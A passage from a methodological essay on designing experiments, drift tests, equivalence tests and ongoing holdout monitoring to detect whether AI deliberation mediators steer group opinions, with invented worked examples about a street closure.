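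In the second example, reading either the arguments or the statement alone raises support by 0.4 points, and reading both raises it by the same amount. We would expect this if the statement only conveyed the members' arguments. But the result doesn't prove that, because 0.4 points might be as far as people were willing to move that day.

The interaction measures how the influences combine. It is how much the statement's effect changes once people have read the arguments, and it is 0 in the first example and −0.4 in the second. Comparing only the bottom two rows with the top two would hide this difference. If changes vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a study needs about 70 groups in each of the four conditions, or 1,400 people in groups of five, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.4.

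Existing experiments cover only some of the four conditions. In the Habermas Machine experiment, the main groups read the statements but not the full arguments, while the opinion-reading groups read the full arguments but not the statements. However, participants were not randomly assigned between the two. In the charity task, members talked to one another in every round, so Parisi and colleagues could compare discussion alone with discussion plus a facilitator, but could not test a facilitator's text on its own. Testing all four conditions requires caucus mediation, where researchers control what members see.

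The extra 0.4 points in the first example could come from a sound argument about ambulances that the mediator added, from a clearer version of a member's own argument, or from the words "our group believes". Even a clear result like this one would therefore not show that the mediator had bypassed anyone's reasoning. Researchers could add a condition in which members read the mediator's arguments as a plain list, without the flowing text or the claim to speak for the group. The difference in results between the list and the statement would measure the effect of presentation.

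### Statements written for another group

Another variant gives some groups a statement that the mediator wrote for a different group discussing the same question. That statement includes whatever the mediator contributes, but unlike a statement written for the group itself, it does not draw on the members' arguments.

Suppose support for closure rises by 0.40 points in groups that read their own statement and by 0.35 points in groups that read a borrowed one. Very little of the rise then depends on what the group's own members wrote. The mediator may have caused the rest, but the arguments may have too. Most groups discussing a street closure will mention traffic, shops and safety, so the borrowed statement may contain much the same arguments as the group's own.

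Researchers can test this by choosing lenders with different opinions. If statements from groups that mostly opposed closure lower support for it, and statements from groups that mostly favoured closure raise support, the lenders' views are influencing readers. If both kinds of statement raise support by about 0.35 points, the mediator is probably slanting everything it writes in the same direction, or the reading groups would have moved that way anyway. Including a condition in which groups read no statement would show which.

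Random borrowing also fixes a flaw in the Habermas Machine's slant test, where each statement's lean depended on the opinions of the group that read it. Assigning statements to groups at random removes that dependence. A link between a statement's lean and its readers' later movement then shows that the statement caused the movement, although the lean may come from the lending group's arguments as well as from the mediator.

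Researchers would deceive participants if they presented another group's statement as the group's own. Labelling it as another group's would remove part of what they want to study, since people may defer to a text because they believe it speaks for their group. As with a hidden author, researchers can instead tell everyone beforehand that the statement may come from their own group or another. Some members will still notice that a borrowed statement ignores what they wrote and reject it for that reason, which would make the group's own arguments seem more influential than they were.

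### Splitting the effect with statistics

After running a mediator swap, researchers may try to divide its total effect using causal mediation analysis. This method estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, which is what "mediation" refers to here, not mediating a discussion. In this case the variable would be argument uptake, the number of arguments for closure that a member has come to accept.

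Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give exact definitions. Let U(A) and U(B) be a member's uptake under mediators A and B, and let Y(B, U(A)) be the rating the member would give under B with the uptake they would have had under A. Then

indirect effect = average of [Y(B, U(B)) − Y(B, U(A))]

direct effect = average of [Y(B, U(A)) − Y(A, U(A))].

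The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Suppose members accept an average of three arguments for closure under B and one under A, and each argument raises their rating by 0.2 points. The two extra arguments produce an indirect effect of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. If the total effect is 0.6 points, the remaining 0.2 points are the direct effect, which covers every route other than uptake.

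Nobody can observe Y(B, U(A)), so estimating it requires two assumptions. First, the choice of mediator must be as good as random, which a lottery guarantees. Second, uptake must be as good as random among members who had the same mediator and the same measured characteristics, which means that no unmeasured factor can cause both uptake and opinion.

The second assumption is hard to defend when the researchers have not randomised the arguments. A resident who quietly dislikes traffic will accept more arguments for closure and also move further towards it, even if the arguments have no effect. Measuring such attitudes in advance helps, but not with causes that arise during the discussion. If B's friendly tone makes some members trust it more, that trust may lead them both to accept its arguments and to follow its lead. Imai and colleagues' method does not allow for such causes, even if the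 researchers measure them.

People may also change their position first, for some other reason, and accept arguments that justify the change afterwards. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments similarly defended opinions they had never held. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) warn in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that asking respondents for an intermediate belief "breaks" an experiment by adding data that nobody randomised.

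### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn a result. They tried it on a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report lowered tolerance of the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, although the confidence interval included zero. An estimated 0.51 points of that was the indirect effect through students' concern for public order.

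The analysis represents hidden causes as a correlation, ρ, between the parts of concern and tolerance that the news report does not explain. The estimated indirect effect would change sign only if ρ were below −0.68. The most obvious hidden cause is political ideology. Imai and colleagues expect conservatives to be both more concerned about order and more tolerant of the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so ideology could not account for the result.

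In a study of the street closure, dislike of traffic would raise both uptake and support. That would make ρ positive, which here exaggerates the indirect effect. In Imai and colleagues' linear model, the indirect effect falls to zero when ρ equals the correlation between uptake and final rating among members with the same mediator. If that correlation were 0.3, a hidden cause producing a ρ of 0.3 would account for the whole apparent effect of arguments. Researchers cannot estimate ρ from the data.

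Randomising the arguments as well as the mediator, as in a factorial experiment, gives firmer results but still doesn't fully identify the indirect effect, as Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) explain in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*. Suppose mediator B gets half the members to accept one more argument, but the argument doesn't change their ratings. The other half would raise their ratings by one point if they accepted it, but B never gets them to. On average, B raises uptake by 0.5 arguments and an argument raises ratings by 0.5 points. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.25 points, but the true effect is zero. Researchers can report the average effect of reading the arguments, and the effect of each mediator when the arguments stay the same, without claiming to have divided the total effect between arguments and mediator.

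### Tasks with a right answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers can at least check whether a facilitator leads groups towards it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* used a hidden-profile task, in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. Groups of three chose one of three candidates for an academic post. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member saw only six of the ten ratings per candidate, and each member's information favoured a different candidate.

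The facilitator, based on GPT-5, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an emerging consensus. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it could not use its own knowledge to steer groups to the best candidate. With a facilitator, the share of groups in which all three members voted for the best candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent.

The paper does not report how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but the number can be worked out from its other results. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private facilitation, and 4.75 times as high with group facilitation, as without a facilitator. With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios and their confidence intervals fit 37 unanimous groups with private facilitation, 38 with group facilitation and 23 without a facilitator. Subtracting the groups that agreed on the correct candidate gives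 the number that agreed on a wrong one.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Agreed on a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Did not all agree | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Groups agreed on a wrong candidate somewhat more often with a facilitator (25 per cent of groups) than without one (17 per cent), though the difference could easily be due to chance. The larger change was in how often groups agreed at all. If facilitation had only raised the share of unanimous groups, and 65 per cent of those groups had still been right, correct consensus would have risen to about 53 per cent, most of the way to the actual 56.5.

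About seven in ten unanimous groups with a facilitator chose the right candidate, compared with about a third if they had picked one of the three candidates at random, so the facilitator didn't necessarily push groups into agreement blindly. But about three in ten were wrong, which is a reason not to treat unanimity as a sign of good reasoning.

Groups can also reach the right answer without reasoning well. In 19 groups, no member had seen enough information to put the best candidate clearly ahead, yet seven of these groups chose that candidate unanimously. Some may have guessed correctly between candidates who looked tied. The evidence that facilitation improves accuracy is mixed. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups shared more facts when GPT-4o facilitated but were no more likely to choose the best city.

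None of this applies directly to questions of value. The hiring task's instructions defined what "best" meant, so members who pooled all the ratings had no reason left to disagree, and researchers could count whether groups did better or worse when the facilitator argued for a rival candidate. Residents could know every fact about a street closure and still weigh children's asthma against ambulance times differently. There is then no independent answer for judging whether a shift in their views is an improvement, and a mediator that argues for a rival policy may steer them by choosing which rival to defend. The paper leaves open whether such a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer.

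Factual questions with right answers can still play a smaller part in studying value debates. After a deliberation about the street, researchers could test whether members hold correct beliefs about ambulance routes and traffic counts. This would detect a mediator that changed opinions with false claims, but not one that selected true claims from only one side.

### Do reasoned changes last longer?

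Someone who went along with the group may drift back within days, while someone who found a good reason still has it a month later. If the whole shift disappears after a week, it probably did not rest on reasons that members had made their own, though a shift that lasts is not necessarily a reasoned one.

But an opinion that lasts may still be the product of steering. Strandberg and colleagues, for example, shifted people's opinions by altering their survey answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. People can find their own reasons for an opinion that came from somewhere else. The effect of a one-sided argument may also last because nobody supplies the other side. And a reasoned change can rightly be short-lived if a member learns something new the following week.

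The test should be whether an opinion depends on the reason the person gives for it. Resistance to counter-arguments in general is a poor test, because a reasonable person should give way to a good one. Suppose residents turned against closure because of ambulances, and researchers then show them a real council plan for a new emergency route. Residents who were persuaded by the ambulance argument should move back at least part of the way. If nobody does, the argument was probably not the basis for their opinion, although some people may be reluctant to change their position twice.

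An opinion that passes this test may still have been steered, because the mediator may have chosen to mention ambulances and leave out asthma. Researchers can examine this kind of selection by adding a stage to the end of a mediator swap. After members have given their ratings, researchers show every group the same complete list of arguments from both sides and ask for ratings again. If the gap between the two sets of groups shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.1, most of it came from arguments that one mediator or the other had left out. If it falls only to 0.5, something else is maintaining it, such as framing, the order in which members heard the arguments, or a wish to stay consistent. Repeating the ratings a month later would show how much of the remaining gap lasts, provided that people from both sets of groups come back in similar numbers.

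## How should a test for drift be registered and run?

A drift test is a statistical test of whether opinions moved in a mediator's direction. Researchers should fix every choice before anyone sees the results. They should first state which side they expect the mediator to favour on each question, then randomly assign whole groups to the mediator or to a comparison arm. Any difference in final ratings between the two arms beyond what chance would explain is steering relative to the comparison arm.

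Researchers should also decide in advance how large a drift must be to matter. Otherwise, if they find no drift, they cannot tell whether the mediator was harmless or the study was too small.

### Why some movement will always look directional

Suppose a citizens' assembly discusses nine questions with a mediator that steers nobody. If researchers test each question for drift at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the tests are independent, they have a 37 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁹). If they test four subgroups, such as age groups, on each question, they run 36 tests and the chance rises to 84 per cent.

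Researchers can also interpret the same shifts in several ways. For example, the shifts in the Habermas Machine's assembly fit both a mostly left-wing slant and a tendency to favour whatever the question proposed. Researchers who look for a pattern only after seeing the results can usually find one.

Pre-registration limits researchers' freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines it as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing the outcomes, usually by posting a plan in an independent registry. The paper points out that a P value below 0.05 means something very different when it comes from one test than from 20 or 200. Even a researcher who runs only one test may have chosen it after looking at the data, so counting the tests is not enough.

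*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* (Ledgerwood, 2018) separates registering a directional prediction from registering an analysis plan. A drift test needs both. Registering the prediction keeps researchers from explaining a shift in either direction after the fact, but they could still try different exclusions until the predicted shift appears unless they also register the analysis plan.

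A vague registration does little good. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result). Trials that also had a registered full analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking. Researchers chose whether to write these plans, so the plans may not be the whole reason for the difference.

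### What to fix before the first group meets

The table shows what a registered plan might contain for an invented study of nine local proposals, including the street closure.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | Nine proposals with their exact wording |
| Mediator's side | The side that blinded raters say its drafts favour, listed for each proposal |
| Outcome | Private rating from 1 to 7, straight after the discussion |
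| Comparison arm | Discussion without a mediator, with the same briefing and time limit |
| Exclusions | Only duplicate accounts |
| Smallest drift that matters | 0.2 points |
| Multiple questions | One main test across all nine, then nine corrected tests |

*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) identifies 34 choices that researchers can exploit and offers them as a checklist for judging registrations. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 plans written on a structured form with 53 written on a looser one. The structured plans left less room for opportunistic choices, although neither format removed it entirely.

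The two arms should run at the same time. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), a pre-registered experiment, randomly assigned whole sessions in July and August 2025 to one of two kinds of AI writing assistance or to none. It added a further condition in May 2026. Comparing that condition with the earlier ones gives weaker evidence, because people's opinions or their familiarity with AI could have changed in between.

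Plans sometimes fail, for example when fewer people turn up than expected. Nosek and colleagues advise reporting each change and the reason for it. Readers are then still better informed than they would be without a plan. Researchers should also publish the result for every registered question. In one sample of registered studies that Nosek and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of the published papers left out at least one outcome.

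### Which end of the scale is the mediator's side?

Researchers have to predict which side the mediator favours using evidence other than the opinion changes they will test. If they see support for closing the street rise and then decide that the mediator must favour closure, the data will match their prediction whether or not the mediator influenced anyone.

Researchers can get that evidence before the study by running a replay on past groups' opinions and having blinded raters score it. If the raters find no consistent lean on a proposal, researchers should leave that proposal out of the main test and register a separate two-sided test for it.

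They then recode the ratings so that a higher number always means more agreement with the mediator. If the mediator favours closing the street, ratings of that proposal stay as they are. If it opposes a new car park, each rating of the car park is subtracted from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6. Without this step, a mediator that strongly favoured some proposals and strongly opposed others could look neutral, because its effects on the ratings would cancel out in the average of the nine proposals.

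In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI's rewriting always shifted the long-run average opinion on abortion in the direction of its own bias. The shift was largest when the simulated users were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Real groups may behave differently, but closely divided questions are a sensible choice for a drift test anyway because ratings have room to move both ways. In each session, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* used the topic on which participants' opinions were most evenly spread, a rule that would suit a registered plan.

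### The model

A suitable model for the final ratings is

final rating = question effect + b × initial rating + d × arm + group effect + remaining variation.

Here "arm" is 1 for groups with the mediator and 0 for the comparison groups. The question effect allows support to differ between proposals, and the group effect allows members of a group to move together. The number of interest is d, which is how much further, on average, groups with the mediator drift towards the mediator's side than the comparison groups do.

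Including the initial rating corrects for chance differences at the start. Suppose the mediator's groups start at 4.50 and the comparison groups at 4.25, nobody steers anyone, and b is 0.8. The final ratings will then differ by about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 points. Comparing only final ratings would suggest a drift of +0.20. Comparing changes would suggest −0.05, because the gap has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.20. The model subtracts the expected 0.20 and correctly estimates zero drift.

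The other members' initial ratings can also affect how far a person drifts. In the AI-free discussions that Li and colleagues studied, members became more extreme by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 in groups with no opposing views, but by only 0.04 points in groups with opposing views. If one arm happened to have more one-sided groups, its average could drift further for that reason alone. Adding the average initial rating of each person's fellow members to the model reduces this problem.

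When each group discusses all nine proposals, the statistical model must also include an effect for each person, because one resident's nine ratings are not independent.

A single d can hide opposing effects. If the mediator moves groups 0.4 points towards its expected side on half the proposals and 0.4 points away from it on the other half, d is zero. The plan should therefore include a second test of whether the effect differs between proposals.

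### How many groups does the test need?

Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drift of 0.2 points at the 5 per cent level, using a two-sided test on one proposal. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If everyone were independent, the study would need

people per arm = 2 × (2.8 × 1.2 / 0.2)² ≈ 565.

But members of a group share a mediator and influence one another, so their changes are not independent. The within-group correlation measures how similar those changes are. If it is 0.1, a tenth of the variation in changes lies between groups. The required sample then grows by a factor called the design effect:

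design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4.

The study needs 565 × 1.4 = 791 people per arm, which rounds up to 159 groups of five. Two arms need 318 groups, or 1,590 people.

With a design effect of 1.4, a test that ignores the grouping and treats members as independent has a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent instead of the intended 5. If the correlation is 0.3, which is possible in a live chat where members work towards an agreement, the rate is about 19 per cent and the study needs 249 groups per arm. Researchers should estimate the correlation from a pilot or an earlier study with the same format.

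Sometimes even the group is too small a unit of analysis. In the network segregation experiment, participants could switch groups between rounds, so people in different groups could influence one another. The researchers randomised whole sessions, so the session is the safer unit.

The nine separate tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Bonferroni's method lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to about 0.0056, which raises the required sample to about 264 groups per arm for each proposal. The single test across all proposals needs no such correction, which is a good reason to make it the main test.

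Planners should recruit extra groups to allow for dropout. Parisi and colleagues excluded a whole group from their charity study if any member left. Their published formula calls for 264 groups in the larger experiment. They recruited 796 people, enough for about 265 groups of three, but only 225 groups finished. At that completion rate, a study that needs 159 complete groups per arm should start with about 188.

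### How to show that drift is too small to matter

A non-significant result does not show that drift is absent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them had relied on a non-significant result. Readers could misread the Habermas Machine's slant regression in the same way.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that drift is small. Researchers choose a margin, such as 0.2 points either way, and run two one-sided tests to see whether they can reject a drift of +0.2 or more and a drift of −0.2 or less. If they can reject both at the 5 per cent level, any drift is probably smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

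These invented results show what can happen.

| Estimated drift | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.17 | −0.09 to 0.19 | No drift that matters |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.29 | Undecided |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Drift, but too small to matter |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.44 | Drift, possibly large enough to matter |

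The first two studies have the same estimate, which is not statistically significant in either, but only the first supports the claim that the mediator is safe on this proposal. Its standard error of 0.07 corresponds to about 159 groups per arm, and a standard error of 0.12 corresponds to about 56. In the fourth study, drift clearly exists, but the interval still includes values just below 0.2. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, which extends the equivalence test so that it can also show that an effect is larger than the margin.

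Equivalence tests need somewhat larger samples. By Lakens's formula, an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a drift of 0.2 points requires about 173 groups per arm if the true drift is zero. If the true drift is a harmless 0.05, it requires about 225, because the estimate tends to fall closer to the 0.2 margin.

Choosing the margin is partly a political judgement. Suppose final ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 points and an average close to neutral. A drift of 0.2 points would then move about 4 per cent of people across the neutral point, enough to turn a 48 per cent minority into a 52 per cent majority. A council that expects close votes should choose a smaller margin and pay for a larger study.

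When a margin has no theoretical or practical basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to study. This may be reasonable in basic research, but it is a poor rule for approving a mediator. A supplier that tested only 20 groups per arm would get a margin of almost 0.6 points, so a smaller study would be held to a more lenient standard.

### Errors in reading changes

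Regression to the mean can look like persuasion. Suppose residents rate the street closure 4.4 on average, and organisers invite only residents who gave it a 2. Some of these people were having an unusually negative day. If people keep on average 80 per cent of their distance from the mean when asked again, their second ratings will average 4.4 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 2.5, a rise of half a point without any discussion. A comparison arm recruited in the same way rises by the same amount, so the difference between the arms is still a fair measure of the mediator's effect. Researchers go wrong when they report only that "opponents moved towards the mediator's side", or compare these residents with people recruited differently.

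The ends of the scale can hide drift. Suppose five people start at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 on a scale that ends at 7, and a mediator pushes each of them up by one point. The person at 7 cannot move, so the mean rises by only 0.8. If most members start at 6 or 7, even a strong push will barely change the mean, and the mediator may pass an equivalence test because of the scale. Parisi and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their measure of agreement, because half of their first-round discussions ended with a score of 91 or more out of 100.

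Researchers usually discover such crowding only when they see the data. Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree that sets out what to do in each case. The plan might exclude a proposal from an equivalence claim if more than a fifth of its initial ratings are at the mediator's end of the scale. They warn that a decision tree can build in bias, for example if its steps are to try one exclusion rule after another until a result becomes significant.

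Dropout is harder to correct because the people who leave may have reacted differently from those who stay. Suppose a mediator has no effect on opinions, and 20 per cent of people in each arm move up one point while 20 per cent move down one point. In the mediator's arm, half of those moving down get annoyed and leave before the final rating. The average change among those who remain is (20 − 10)/90, or +0.11 points. Adjusting for initial ratings does not remove this error, because those who left may have started with the same ratings as everyone else.

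Similar dropout rates in each arm are reassuring but not conclusive, since different kinds of people may leave each one. When researchers can get final ratings from people who drop out, they should count those ratings in the arm to which each person was randomly assigned. They should also not discard a whole group when one member leaves. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of leaving, this rule would remove about 23 per cent of groups of five, and the share may be higher among groups in which the mediator caused friction.

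### Did the self-reflection chatbot steer anyone?

Two arms can show equal amounts of change even when one mediator steers strongly. Suppose half the people in one arm move up one point and half move down one point, while everyone in the other arm moves up one point. The average absolute change, which ignores direction, is 1 point in both arms, but the average signed change is 0 in the first and +1 in the second.

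Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their experiment on self-reflection before group discussion, with 1,173 people in 391 groups. People moved about equally far in the three conditions, from an average of 0.73 points with the chatbot to 0.79 with the irrelevant video, which the researchers took as a sign of no steering. These are averages of absolute changes, so they don't show which direction people moved. An average absolute change of 0.73 points is compatible with any average signed change from −0.73 to +0.73.

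The paper separately reports that the direction of change did not differ between conditions. That is the relevant claim, but the paper gives no signed averages or confidence intervals for each condition, so readers cannot tell how large a difference between conditions is consistent with the data. For example, the average shift of −0.34 points on facial recognition combines all three conditions, and it would be the same if chatbot users had moved by −0.54 and participants in each of the other two conditions by −0.24.

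The experiment would probably have missed a true difference of 0.3 points between conditions. It had about 130 people per policy in each condition. If the standard deviation and within-group correlation were the same as in the street example, the difference between two conditions on one policy would have a standard error of about 0.16. The result would then be non-significant more often than not, and the 90 per cent interval would be too wide to fit within a margin of 0.2.

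The ratings taken directly after reflection offer a better test. The chatbot was the only AI in the experiment, and participants had not yet met their groups, so their answers were still independent. Chatbot users moved by 0.42 points in absolute terms, compared with 0.30 after the written exercise and 0.24 after the video. The chatbot therefore produced extra movement, which does not show in the overall figures because its users then moved less during the discussion. A drift test should establish whether the extra movement favoured one side of each policy.

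If signed changes at this stage had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, the standard error for one policy would be about 0.10. An estimate close to zero could then pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

The test would need no new data. Li and colleagues analysed the survey answers with nearly the model described above, including initial position, policy and group effects. But they report how extreme people's positions were, which again removes the direction. Running the same model on the original seven-point ratings, separately for each policy, would give the missing estimates. Li and colleagues mention no pre-registration, so a reanalysis would be exploratory, but it could still reveal a large drift or rule one out.

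This chatbot's instructions prohibited arguing for either side or praising anyone's position, and most users rated it as neutral, so there is reason to expect little steering from it. But the paper acknowledges that a carefully designed "neutral" AI could still influence opinion unintentionally.

### Checking a mediator in use

A mediator that passes a drift test may behave differently on new topics or after a software update, so a council or platform needs to keep testing it. The simplest way is to keep a holdout, a small random share of groups that get a reference procedure instead of the current mediator. The reference might be a human mediator, an earlier version of the AI or an unmediated discussion.

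A holdout can be small if the service is large. Suppose a platform runs 1,700 groups a year and assigns 5 per cent of them, or 85, to the reference. Under the same assumptions as before, it has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drift of 0.2 points over the year. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdout, because the other 1,615 groups are a much larger sample. Organisers should draw the holdout separately for each question, because otherwise the two sets of groups might discuss different topics. They also need to record the mediator's expected side before each new question goes live.

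With continuous monitoring, people may be tempted to check the results often and stop when they like the answer. *Comparing dream to reality* calls this optional stopping and warns that such flexibility can greatly increase false positives. A platform that runs a separate test on each month's groups has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A supplier could also stop collecting data after the first reassuring month. The plan should fix the test dates and use a stricter threshold for each test, such as 0.05/12 for monthly checks.

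A new model version needs a new test, even if the supplier describes the update as minor. Replaying stored opinions through the new version can detect changes in the mediator's writing before any groups use it. If the drafts look acceptable, the platform can randomly assign groups to the old and new versions for a few weeks and run an equivalence test on the final ratings.

The platform should compare every new version with a fixed reference, such as a stored copy of the first approved version. If it compared each version only with the one before, four updates that each add 0.1 points of drift could all pass with a margin of 0.2, yet together they would move groups by 0.4 points. If the supplier withdraws the reference version, a stable pool of human mediators is the next best choice.

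A single citizens' assembly with 20 groups cannot run this test alone, because a 5 per cent holdout would be one group. Councils that use the same mediator could pool their results under one registered plan, or require the supplier to fund the test and let an independent team run it.
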